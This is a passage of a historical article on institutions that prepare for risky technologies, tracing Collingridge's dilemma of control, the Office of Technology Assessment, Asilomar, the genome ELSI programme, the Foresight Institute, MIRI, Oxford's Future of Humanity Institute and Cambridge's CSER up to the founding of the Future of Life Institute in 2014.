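# Preparing for advanced AI by deliberate choice: the Future of Life Institute and the institutes like it

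## Preparing for a technology before it arrives: the idea and its first institutions, 1972 to 2000

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is a non-profit organisation that tries to influence how governments, companies and researchers develop powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI), biotechnology and nuclear technology. In *Our mission*, the institute says it aims to "steer transformative technology towards benefiting life and away from extreme large-scale risks". Volunteers ran it at first, with co-founder Victoria Krakovna as coordinator. In *About us*, it now reports a full-time staff of more than 20, most of whom work on policy, outreach or grantmaking.

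A transformative technology is one powerful enough to change how most people live, or whether they survive. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task, and superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best people at essentially all of them. Researchers do not all define these terms the same way, so some of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive is about what would count as AGI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's prospects. This includes some outcomes that people would survive, such as a permanent worldwide tyranny.

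Societies have mostly dealt with technology reactively, learning from its harms after they occur. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) favours a proactive approach, which means studying the harms and preventing them beforehand. It grants that some aspects of the future are impossible to forecast, but holds that many problems "must be planned for before they are fully manifest". Its founders later added that some mistakes leave nobody able to learn from them. Both the idea and its best-known difficulty are much older than the institute.

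### The dilemma of control

In 1980 David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described that difficulty in his book *The Social Control of Technology* and called it the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

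The car, one of Collingridge's own cases, shows how the steps follow from each other. In 1908 Britain had few cars and few people who depended on them for a living, so Parliament could have restricted them easily. That year the MP Harold Cox asked the government to consider keeping motor vehicles capable of more than fifteen miles an hour off the public highway (Hansard, 1908). He argued that fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed road surfaces, and the minister, John Burns, agreed that speed contributed to both problems. These problems were real and already visible, but nobody could yet have measured what mass car ownership would do to the layout of cities or to how much people walk.

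The United States went from about 8,000 registered vehicles in 1900 to almost 500,000 in 1910. As car use spread, its larger effects became clear. *Locked into the car* (2018), by the Australian Council of Learned Academies (ACOLA), lists congestion, accidents, sedentary lives and the land that vehicles take up, alongside a gain in personal freedom. But the same growth had produced roads, car parks and repair shops, and with them what ACOLA calls technological lock-in. Households had chosen homes that they could reach only by car. Engineers had sealed the roads with tar to keep down the dust, and sealed roads suited cars better. By 1970, a government that wanted fewer cars faced costs and opposition that Cox's proposal would never have met.

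People know too little about a technology early on to control it well, and later they lack the power to, because firms, workers and customers have arranged their affairs around it and resist changes. Collingridge called this later state entrenchment.

Collingridge distrusted forecasts and expert optimism. Rather than trying to forecast better, he advised preferring technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct at low cost. In Genus and Stirling's summary, he suggested keeping several technical options open, favouring many small units over a few huge ones, and avoiding large fixed investments when nobody knows what it would cost to undo them. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and specialised infrastructure. He also described how a forecast can bring about what it predicts, which he called the hedging circle. Electricity planners assume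 high demand, just in case, and build power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks sound. An institute that publishes predictions about a coming technology has to consider that it might help bring about what it predicts.

His critics found gaps in his approach. Genus and Stirling point out that he wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but never explained how to identify them beforehand or how they would hold their own against stronger interests. His preference for correctable technologies also gives little help with a technology that may allow no correction.

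The dilemma is less disabling in practice than it sounds, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article that looks back over some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. A new technology does not necessarily bring a new kind of harm. Its fuel, emissions and waste obey familiar physics and chemistry, so regulators can often work out the danger before they understand the invention, and even when they start late they tend to catch up. Civil aviation and nuclear power present a harder problem because their accidents are rare and have complex causes. In these fields, engineers built in several layers of protection, and a small number of competent operators ran the equipment. The article gives zero projected radiation deaths for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected cancer deaths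 for Chernobyl in 1986. By comparison, coal-fired power stations in the United States caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone.

The comparison is a strong answer to the view that advance control never works. But the article says that letting rules lag behind a technology and catch up later counts as success only if nature undergoes no sudden collapse or irreversible change in the meantime. *Social Control of Technological Risks* also includes diffuse, expansive and weakly defined technological capabilities among the hard cases, along with harms that depend heavily on how people and governments react to an invention. AGI, as defined above, seems to fit both descriptions.

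### What a deliberate choice requires

People who want to prepare for a technology usually say that society should choose it and not drift into it. The phrase needs some content before anyone can ask whether a given institution delivered such a choice. A deliberate choice, in the sense used here, is a decision about a technology that somebody takes before events settle the matter, and it has four conditions:

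1. Somebody describes the options in time, while more than one of them is still open.
2. Somebody weighs the evidence about those options, including the evidence that nothing much is wrong.
3. The person or body that decides is entitled to do so, by law or by some other claim that the people affected could accept.
4. The decider can enforce the decision, against those who dislike it as well as those who agree.

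These conditions are a yardstick for analysis. Neither Collingridge nor FLI holds them as doctrine, and one could argue for others. A choice can meet them and still be wrong, and it need not favour restraint. A legislature that hears the evidence and votes to build the technology has chosen deliberately. The condition about who is entitled to decide is the most open to dispute, since scientists, voters, investors and people in other countries may all have a claim. The dilemma of control affects timing, evidence and enforcement together, because a decision is easiest to enforce when there is the least evidence to base it on.

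### Forecasters, and an office for Congress

The first professional organisations for studying the future produced forecasts. The Institute for the Future, set up in 1968 by former researchers from the RAND Corporation and others, sold long-range studies to government and business. Its best-known tool, the Delphi method, came from RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. In this method, an organiser sends the same questions to a group of experts, such as when they expect some invention, and they answer separately and anonymously. The organiser then shows them the spread of answers, with reasons, and asks them to reconsider. The estimates usually draw closer together after a few rounds. Anonymity keeps famous or forceful members from swaying the group. However, experts can agree and still be wrong, and the institute had no power to make decisions for its clients,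 who were free to ignore its studies.

In the 1960s members of the United States Congress complained that they voted on vast technical programmes with hardly any experts of their own (Congressional Research Service, 2020, *The Office of Technology Assessment*). Senator Edward Bartlett, who proposed a congressional science office in 1963, objected that committees relied on testimony from the same scientists who would spend the money. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Peter Blair, who wrote a history of the resulting Office of Technology Assessment, notes that many saw it as part of a wider effort by Congress to reassert itself against Richard Nixon's presidency. Congress did want foresight, but its struggle with the executive branch also helped to get the bill passed.

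*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* gave the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) the basic task of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts of the applications of technology". It also required the OTA to identify alternative methods and programmes and compare their effects. A comment on the new act in *Resources*, the magazine that published *The genie in the bottle*, stressed that assessment could be used to speed up technologies as well as slow them down, since the market may neglect inventions from which no single producer can profit for long.

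A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set policy for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Any congressional committee chairman could request a study, and so could the board, or the director after consulting the board. The board could issue subpoenas and the office could demand information from federal agencies, but the act barred OTA from running its own laboratories and gave it no power to approve, delay or forbid anything. Congress was to use the findings as one factor in its decisions. The board first met on 10 April 1973, seven months before OTA received any funding, according to OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996).

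A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) began with informal talks between OTA and committee staff. The committee then made a formal request, OTA wrote a proposal, and OTA's board decided whether to go ahead. OTA describes the next steps in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. It picked an advisory panel, gathered data, hired contractors, and held workshops and site visits. Staff wrote a draft, reviewers inside and outside the office criticised it, and the revised text went to the director and the board. Panel members did not have to agree. OTA says it sought a wide diversity of views on the panels and kept responsibility for the conclusions itself. Nearly 5,000 outside people took part in its panels and workshops each year. Its reports laid out courses of action and their likely effects without recommending one.

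Staff at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) perhaps had more say in choosing studies than the formal procedure gave them. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, observed in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (1984) that OTA staff suggested ideas for studies to committees, which then "requested" them. Heritage meant this partly as a criticism, but it is hard to see how else an early-warning office could work, because a committee cannot ask about a technology it has not heard of.

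Over its life OTA produced some 750 assessments, papers and other documents, on a budget that grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Its effect on law is hard to isolate, but it can be traced in some cases. In 1983 the office found very little research showing that lie detectors work for screening employees. Members of Congress cited that finding in arguing for restrictions, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using the machines this way. Lie detectors had by then been in use for decades, so the office was correcting an established practice rather than providing the early indications that the law that created it had asked for.

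When OTA did assess a technology that had not been built, critics accused it of political bias. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, and a study for OTA cast doubt on whether it could work. Heritage accused OTA staff of caring more about discrediting the plan than about balanced analysis, and Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Three reviewers commended the study, though OTA's director had chosen them and Heritage described them as unsympathetic to missile defence. Representative Rush Holt said in 2016 that the office had simply reported that the technology would not work as claimed. The Congressional Research Service records all of this without taking a side. The quarrel illustrates a hazard of early assessment, which is that without a working system to test,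 each side can attribute an unwelcome finding to its author's politics. In a report for the Wilson Center in Washington, Richard Sclove went further and faulted OTA for implying that such analysis can be free of value judgements.

The most common complaint about OTA was that it was slow. A full report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that too often the reports "came well after the decisions had been made". This was a serious criticism of an office meant to give early warning, though the thoroughness that slowed the reports also made people trust them. In 1995 a new Republican majority was cutting government spending, starting with Congress's own. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, told the House that OTA had done a good job but that other bodies did the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied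 that the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, employed auditors and accountants, not scientists. Packard's side won, and Congress voted $3.6 million to close the office in an orderly way.

The law that created OTA is still in force, but Congress stopped funding the office. The audit agency took up part of the work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. Judged by the conditions for a deliberate choice, OTA described options and weighed evidence well, though often too late, and the legislature it advised had the right to decide and the power to enforce its decisions. But no statute could make the legislature want to act on the advice, or even keep receiving it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that technology assessment in general rarely guided collective decisions in advance, and either moved on to easier questions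 or became a procedural formality.

### Asilomar: the scientists stop themselves

Molecular biologists, meanwhile, tried a different arrangement. By 1973 they could cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside a bacterium. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some researchers worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences, the country's leading scientific society, to look into the risk. The Academy turned to Paul Berg of Stanford University, who had already postponed an experiment of this kind after a colleague objected.

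In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two classes of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories had no authority over anyone, and they admitted that their concern rested on judgement rather than evidence. Laboratories nevertheless appear to have complied. It helped that the request was narrow and explicitly temporary, and that the few laboratories involved were run by scientists who knew one another.

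About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should follow. They agreed to resume most of the work, with containment matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would matter less. A few kinds of experiment stayed off limits.

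In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines with four levels of physical containment. A laboratory that broke them could lose its grant. Private companies did not face this penalty but followed the rules voluntarily. Later experiments found that the standard laboratory strain colonised the gut poorly, and no one found an illness that could be traced to recombinant DNA. NIH began loosening the guidelines in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed little or no special approval.

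Several of the scientists came to think that they had raised a false alarm and put their colleagues to needless trouble. It seems fairer to say that they did what Collingridge would shortly recommend, and acted without knowing the risks, using rules that were easy to relax. In 1974 nobody could have known how the tests would turn out, and a delay of some months did little harm because no industry yet depended on the technique. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists dangers that arise from research itself, before anybody has deployed a product, among those that societies have managed relatively well, and Asilomar fits that pattern.

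The people who drew up the rules had a weak claim to decide the matter, because most of them wanted to do the experiments themselves. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Not everyone accepted this. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, halted the riskier work within the city and appointed a board of ordinary citizens to study the question. After several months of hearings, the board concluded that the research could go ahead with a few extra safeguards, which the council wrote into a local law. The board reached much the same answer as the experts, but the way it did so gave people living near the laboratories more reason to accept it.

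### Ethics inside the Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA, took another course by paying for the study of its own consequences. James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the project's first head at NIH, announced in 1988 that part of the budget would go to ethics. The programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) started in 1990 with about 3 per cent of the NIH genome budget, a share that later rose to 5 per cent. This was more money than bioethics had ever received, and it came while scientists were still building the maps and machines the project needed.

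ELSI could decide which studies to fund, but it could not slow the sequencing and had no authority over companies that sold genetic tests. In 1992 a House committee complained that the programme had no reliable way of turning research into policy, and called for an independent advisory body. It is unclear whether a programme funded from a project's budget would ever advise against that project, but the question never seriously arose with ELSI.

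ELSI's influence is clearest in insurance. Scholars it funded, and a task force that reported in 1993, warned that insurers might refuse people because of their genes. In 1996 Congress limited the use of genetic information in group health insurance, and in 2008 it forbade health insurers and employers to discriminate on genetic grounds. Patients' groups and sympathetic legislators also pushed for those laws, so ELSI deserves only some of the credit. Still, scholars had written about the problem before cheap genetic testing reached the public, and Congress acted before discrimination had become a common business practice. ELSI had little effect on the direction of the science itself. Genus and Stirling mention later efforts to address the approach's limitations, mainly by involving the public more actively.

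### The Foresight Institute and a technology that did not exist

Unlike OTA, Asilomar and ELSI, which all had government backing sooner or later, the Foresight Institute had only its founders behind it. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer, and Christine Peterson set it up in California in 1986, the year Drexler published *Engines of Creation*. The book described molecule-sized machines, which he called assemblers, that would build objects one molecule at a time. Such machines might make almost anything cheaply, including copies of themselves. Drexler warned that a self-copying machine that escaped control could consume living matter faster than anyone could respond, and that the first state to build assemblers might gain overwhelming military power. He expected the technology to come whether or not people were ready, and the institute's purpose was to help them prepare.

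No legislature had asked the Foresight Institute to do this work, and it had no authority over anyone, but it could bring people together. It held a research conference on nanotechnology in 1989 and many more afterwards, awarded prizes for progress, and circulated Drexler's arguments among engineers and programmers who might one day work on the technology. Foresight was promoting the same technology it warned about. Its founders saw no contradiction, since they thought the benefits would be enormous and wanted careful people to develop it first, but combining promotion with warning would trouble later institutes as well.

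After a workshop in 1999, the Foresight Institute drafted guidelines for developers. The central rule was that no self-copying machine should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A designer could, for example, make the machine depend on a fuel found only in the factory. This resembled the use of weakened bacteria agreed at Asilomar, but the biologists of 1975 already had bacteria to weaken and a funding agency that could withhold grants, while Foresight was writing rules for a machine that existed only as a proposed design. Chemists disputed whether anyone could make an assembler, and the large federal nanotechnology programme that began in 2000 mostly funded materials, electronics and chemistry. Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler of the kind Drexler described, so the guidelines have never been tested.

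## Institutes for the study of humanity's survival, 2000 to 2014

Three organisations founded between 2000 and 2012 studied humanity's survival. The first, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had early ties to the Foresight Institute. In May 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 20, rushed out a new version of his design for a smarter-than-human machine in time for a Foresight gathering, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins.

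The Singularity Institute used "singularity" to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. *The Singularity Institute* (Nova, 2004) reproduces its explanation of the name, which is that people's models of the future break down once that future contains minds smarter than their own, just as physicists' models break down at the centre of a black hole.

The founders meant to build such a mind. Yudkowsky had given his reasons in January 2000 in *The Plan to Singularity*. Like Drexler, he feared nanotechnology, which he named as the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He thought AI was the best candidate for creating a being powerful enough to prevent that, so he saw developing it quickly as a safety measure. He withdrew large parts of the plan that September, but the intention to build remained. When the institute obtained charitable status in 2001, he announced in *Singularity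 Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to bring about the Singularity directly. Until 2006 its tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant having benevolent goals.

Later accounts differ about this founding aim. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that became one of the institute's main funders, says the original mission was to "help humanity prepare for the moment when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence". The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says in its own history that the goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and the documents of 2000 and 2001 support this. Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. The institute then moved most of its research to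 what people now call alignment, the problem of giving such a machine goals that fit human values.

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) argued that once machines are better than people at designing AI, they could redesign themselves repeatedly and quickly produce agents far more intelligent than any person. Whether that went well would depend on the goals programmers had given the machines, so someone had to solve the problem beforehand. The plan described the institute as the only organisation dedicated to catastrophic risks from AI. Its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, drew about 1,000 people, and its discussion site LessWrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month. But the plan also proposed arranging lines of credit, because the institute kept running short of cash when it had to pay salaries or rent a venue.

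In December 2012 Singularity University acquired the Summit, and the institute agreed to give up its name to avoid confusion with the university (MIRI, 2013). The director, Muehlhauser, wrote in *Greetings From The Executive Director* that the new name also suited a shift towards technical research. That research began with a four-person workshop in November 2012. The institute, which had once hoped to speed up the development of advanced AI, later called for a halt to it.

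### A three-year institute at Oxford

Yudkowsky had posted his plan to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, who want to radically improve human biology and lifespans. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who had joined the Extropians in the 1990s, was by then on his way to an academic career at Oxford, and he set out the idea of existential risk in a 2002 paper. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom learned through a fellow philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that the computing entrepreneur James Martin planned to fund research on the future at Oxford, and he made his case to the university's fundraising office. In 2005 Martin gave over £70 million, then the largest gift in Oxford's history. A small part of it started the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom led, and paid for a few people for three years.

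One of those people, the researcher Anders Sandberg, wrote the fullest history of FHI, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He calls it an epitaph and warns that it is neither complete nor unbiased. He finds it surprising that the institute started at all, because academic funders like a topic to have prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI's topics had none of these. Martin cared less about these because he believed that the present century would make or break humanity. His school at Oxford paid FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million by 2014. The school's other institutes worked on specific problems, while FHI looked for long-term issues that cut across them. The school's head, Ian Goldin, also pressed researchers to explain how their findings could change anything.

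On its first website, in October 2005, FHI said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". It had three salaried researchers and a director, who also had to do work that funders would pay for. The European Union funded their first big project, on the ethics of enhancing human abilities, from 2006 to 2008. The staff tried to deliver what the grant required while protecting time for the questions they cared about more.

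Between November 2005 and July 2007 FHI counted 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, five books, and 20 reprints and translations, with another 32 papers in preparation, a large output for so few people. Sandberg admits, however, that researchers may have done a fair amount of this work to satisfy grants, so the totals are better evidence of effort than of progress on humanity's prospects.

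### How FHI chose a question and what it did next

In FHI's first progress report, in April 2006, Bostrom called its research agenda "opportunistic". The institute would take up questions that researchers could analyse, preferring those whose answers would most improve humanity's ability to navigate its future. Staff also asked where their own effort would add most, and left worthy topics to others who could handle them just as well. By 2016 the website had turned this into three tests. A question had to be critically important, unduly neglected, and open to at least some useful new insight. The last test excluded important questions that nobody knew how to begin answering.

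Sandberg compares a typical research topic at FHI to a seedling in a greenhouse. The institute would find a subject that other academics overlooked or laughed at, and produce a few results to show that progress was possible. It then used workshops, books and research agendas to draw in other people until a field existed, a step researchers call field-building. Once the field could survive by itself, FHI was supposed to let it go and start on something else.

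Existential risk went through all of these stages. The obvious difficulty was estimating the chance of an event that has never happened. Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, who later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, addressed part of this problem in 2005. A long record of survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because no one would be left to record an extinction. Their paper corrected for this effect and still derived an upper limit on the risk, including the risk from kinds of catastrophe nobody had yet thought of.

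A second paper, by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), concerned very small probabilities. Suppose that physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a particle accelerator will destroy the Earth. Their argument may contain a mistake, so the chance of disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

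Suppose, with invented figures, that one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one-in-ten-thousand chance of disaster. The second part then comes to one in ten million, a hundred times the physicists' figure. The three researchers applied this reasoning to actual safety studies of accelerators and found the studies somewhat flawed. But people can only guess at the risk that remains if an argument is wrong, so the formula is more useful for showing that a tiny estimate deserves little confidence than for replacing it.

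These results allowed FHI to ask other academics to join in. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky spoke, and Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited a book of essays called *Global Catastrophic Risks*. The research continued, and in 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall used fossil evidence to put an upper limit on the rate at which natural hazards would drive humans extinct. Sandberg considers this a strong case that most of the danger now comes from people. However, the fossils can only show that the natural risk is low, so estimating the human-made risk requires separate arguments.

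FHI held a workshop in 2007 on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a human mind into a computer, and published a technical roadmap in 2008, but the field remained small. The ethics of human enhancement attracted plenty of academic and public interest, yet by 2010 FHI was winding down its work on the subject because the likely effect over the coming years looked minor compared with that of work on catastrophic risks and AI. Dropping a popular subject for this reason is good evidence that the institute took its own rule seriously.

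### The turn to AI

FHI's members had talked about danger from AI for years without making it a core part of their research. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk, with a chapter on what would happen if an AI became far more capable than people, especially by improving itself. That chapter outgrew the rest and became the whole book, *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014 and sold very well.

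The institute turned more toward AI as the manuscript developed. In January 2011 it circulated an early draft at its first conference explicitly about AI, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded company DeepMind was one of the speakers. It hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on the technical side of AI safety. Many practitioners doubted that the subject had any real science in it, so FHI's staff began to attend and publish at the practitioners' conferences. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the main address at a meeting FHI hosted in 2013.

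From 2013 to 2016 the reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI £0.9 million to study whether insurers were endangering themselves by all relying on the same few catastrophe models. The work led to a scoring system for such risks, but Sandberg calls the project "not a natural fit", and FHI later passed it to another Oxford institute.

*Superintelligence* made it much easier for FHI to raise money. Ough reports that Elon Musk, who publicly praised the book, soon became a donor. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and FHI's staff eventually grew to about 40. In 2017 Allan Dafoe joined to set up an AI governance programme, since even a technical solution to AI safety would be of little use if developers or governments failed to apply it. The programme became FHI's largest team.

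An appendix to Sandberg's report lists FHI's official goals over the years, and the wording shifts gradually from understanding the future to improving it. In 2005 FHI promised to study how technology might change human beings. In 2007 it added that it would study how people could "better understand, evaluate, and respond to radical change". In 2011 its goal was "to clarify the choices that will shape humanity's long-term future", which is close to the first condition for a deliberate choice, that somebody describe the options in time. By 2017 it was exploring "what we can do now to ensure a long flourishing future". Sandberg thinks the aims stayed fairly constant, with research always the means. He is probably right about the means, but ensuring a good outcome is a larger task than evaluating humanity's prospects, and it gives a group more reason to seek out governments and companies.

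### A second centre, at Cambridge

The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Rees had been warning since the start of the century that, for the first time in the Earth's 45 million centuries, one species could determine the planet's future. According to CSER, the founders wanted to direct a small part of Cambridge's intellect and reputation "to the task of ensuring that our own species has a long-term future". Its formal aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. It also says it wants people to enjoy the benefits of technology.

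CSER had close ties to Oxford. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, did much to establish the centre and became its first executive director. Sandberg calls the two institutes siblings that took different approaches to the same questions. CSER divided its effort more evenly among biology, the environment and AI, and relied from the beginning on the standing of famous scientists, including Stephen Hawking, who sat on its advisory panel. It was slow to build up a staff, and its first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015, three years after it was founded.

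### The freeze and the closure of FHI

FHI had grown larger than the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it and through which it had to hire and receive money. In 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising funds or recruiting. Much of the £13.3 million went unspent. The governance team left in 2021 to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and many younger researchers went elsewhere. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the university closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

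Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His colleagues had a joke unit of administrative effort, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails needed to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Ough gives an example with larger consequences. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project at FHI and wanted to extend it worldwide, partly to warn of a second wave. The plan required outside software engineers, and a donor offered the money, but the extension never happened because accepting the grant proved too difficult for the university.

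Other former members partly blamed FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He thought Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Ough also found that the faculty and FHI judged success differently, with the faculty valuing papers in respected philosophy journals and FHI wanting ideas that might improve the world. The Global Priorities Institute, which asked similarly broad questions in a more conventional academic style, outlasted FHI under the same faculty.

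In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. He called the email disgusting. The university suspended him and investigated, and in August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere. Bostrom says the university later told him that the affair had nothing to do with FHI's closure, and that the stated reason was a lack of administrative capacity to manage the institute. Oxford has not contradicted this, and its public statement mentions only a regular review of how best to organise research.

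The evidence is one-sided because nearly all of it comes from people who worked at FHI. The faculty's chairman declined to speak to Ough, whose magazine also receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor. Still, the insiders' criticisms are worth taking seriously, and Sandberg's own list of failures largely matches them. He writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics, misjudged several times how its messages would sound to the rest of Oxford, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

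Sandberg attributes FHI's success to patience and to its willingness to write about subjects before they became respectable. He concludes that long-term money with few conditions is worth more than a large sum. FHI gave most staff short contracts and extended only about 30 per cent of them, which allowed it to take chances on unusual people. FHI's last years suggest that independence from donors is not enough. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment by taking away its budget, whereas FHI had millions of pounds that its host would not let it use.

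### Who took up the questions

The Future of Humanity Institute says in its closing statement that AI companies, government agencies, non-profit organisations and academic centres now pursue topics that once barely survived in a single philosophy department. No single organisation replaced the institute. The Centre for the Governance of AI is its most direct descendant, and AI Impacts, which surveys experts about the future of AI, grew out of a project by Katja Grace, Owain Evans and others at FHI. Ord moved to AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, as Martin's school is now called, and Sandberg moved to the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Jan Leike, who spent time at FHI, later led alignment research at OpenAI and then joined its competitor Anthropic.

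It is difficult to say how much of this FHI caused. Its claim is strongest for the governance centre, which was once its own team. Sandberg acknowledges that on many other topics FHI was not the only early participant, and that its wider network often did most of the field-building. FHI's topics also passed to AI companies as staff moved there, and those researchers lost the freedom they had at Oxford to study a dangerous technology without having to sell it.

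CSER survived by joining a larger body. In 2023 Cambridge brought it together with two AI research centres in the Institute for Technology and Humanity, where they share a common structure but each continues its own work. The institute still listed CSER as one of its three centres in September 2026. The University of Cambridge introduced S. M. Amadae as CSER's new director in May 2026. The centre now trains students as well as doing research. According to *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (Feder, 2026), the first class of its master's degree in global risk and resilience, about 30 people from 14 countries, graduated in July, and CSER plans to admit doctoral students in autumn 2027.

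CSER's researchers have also worked inside government agencies and taken part in role-playing exercises with military leaders, to show them how easily their decisions could make conflict more likely. Amadae told Feder that the players were strikingly easy to talk into buying more kinds of weapons. This is anecdotal, but it shows why CSER wants to reach officials before a crisis.

Only a handful of centres study several existential risks together, since most specialists keep to one, such as nuclear war or climate change. Stanford has an initiative of this kind, and the physicist Daniel Holz founded the Existential Risk Laboratory at the University of Chicago a few years after CSER began. More than 100 students have completed the laboratory's summer programme since 2022. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn also co-founded, partly funds the laboratory. Tallinn spoke at the institute's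 launch in May 2014, according to CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). The institute was not part of a university, so it could hire staff and raise money without a faculty's permission.

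## The Future of Life Institute's founding argument, 2014 to 2016

Tallinn was one of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The others were Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who became FLI's president; Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a doctoral student in psychology; Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; and Krakovna, then a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. They launched FLI at MIT on 24 May 2014 with a panel discussion on the benefits and risks of future technology.

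*FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) lists the speakers and their subjects. Alan Alda, an actor and television science presenter, moderated. George Church, a geneticist at Harvard Medical School, spoke about synthetic biology, and his colleague Ting Wu spoke about personal genetics. Andrew McAfee of MIT discussed the wealth and inequality that new machines might bring. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, covered autonomous weapons and the near future of AI, while Tallinn covered its long-term future. According to CSER, they also discussed how scientists can argue for safe technological progress. The Future of Humanity Institute, which advertised the event, named Tallinn, Church, Alda and Wilczek as members of the new institute's board, so most of the people on stage already belonged to the institute, and nobody on the panel came from government.

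In its first mission statement, the institute promised to catalyse and support research and initiatives for "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future". The statement mentioned "positive ways for humanity to steer its own course" but did not single out AI or any other technology. Research would supply the evidence that a deliberate choice requires, and the visions would supply the options, but the founders left open who should decide and how anyone would enforce the decision.

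### The wisdom race

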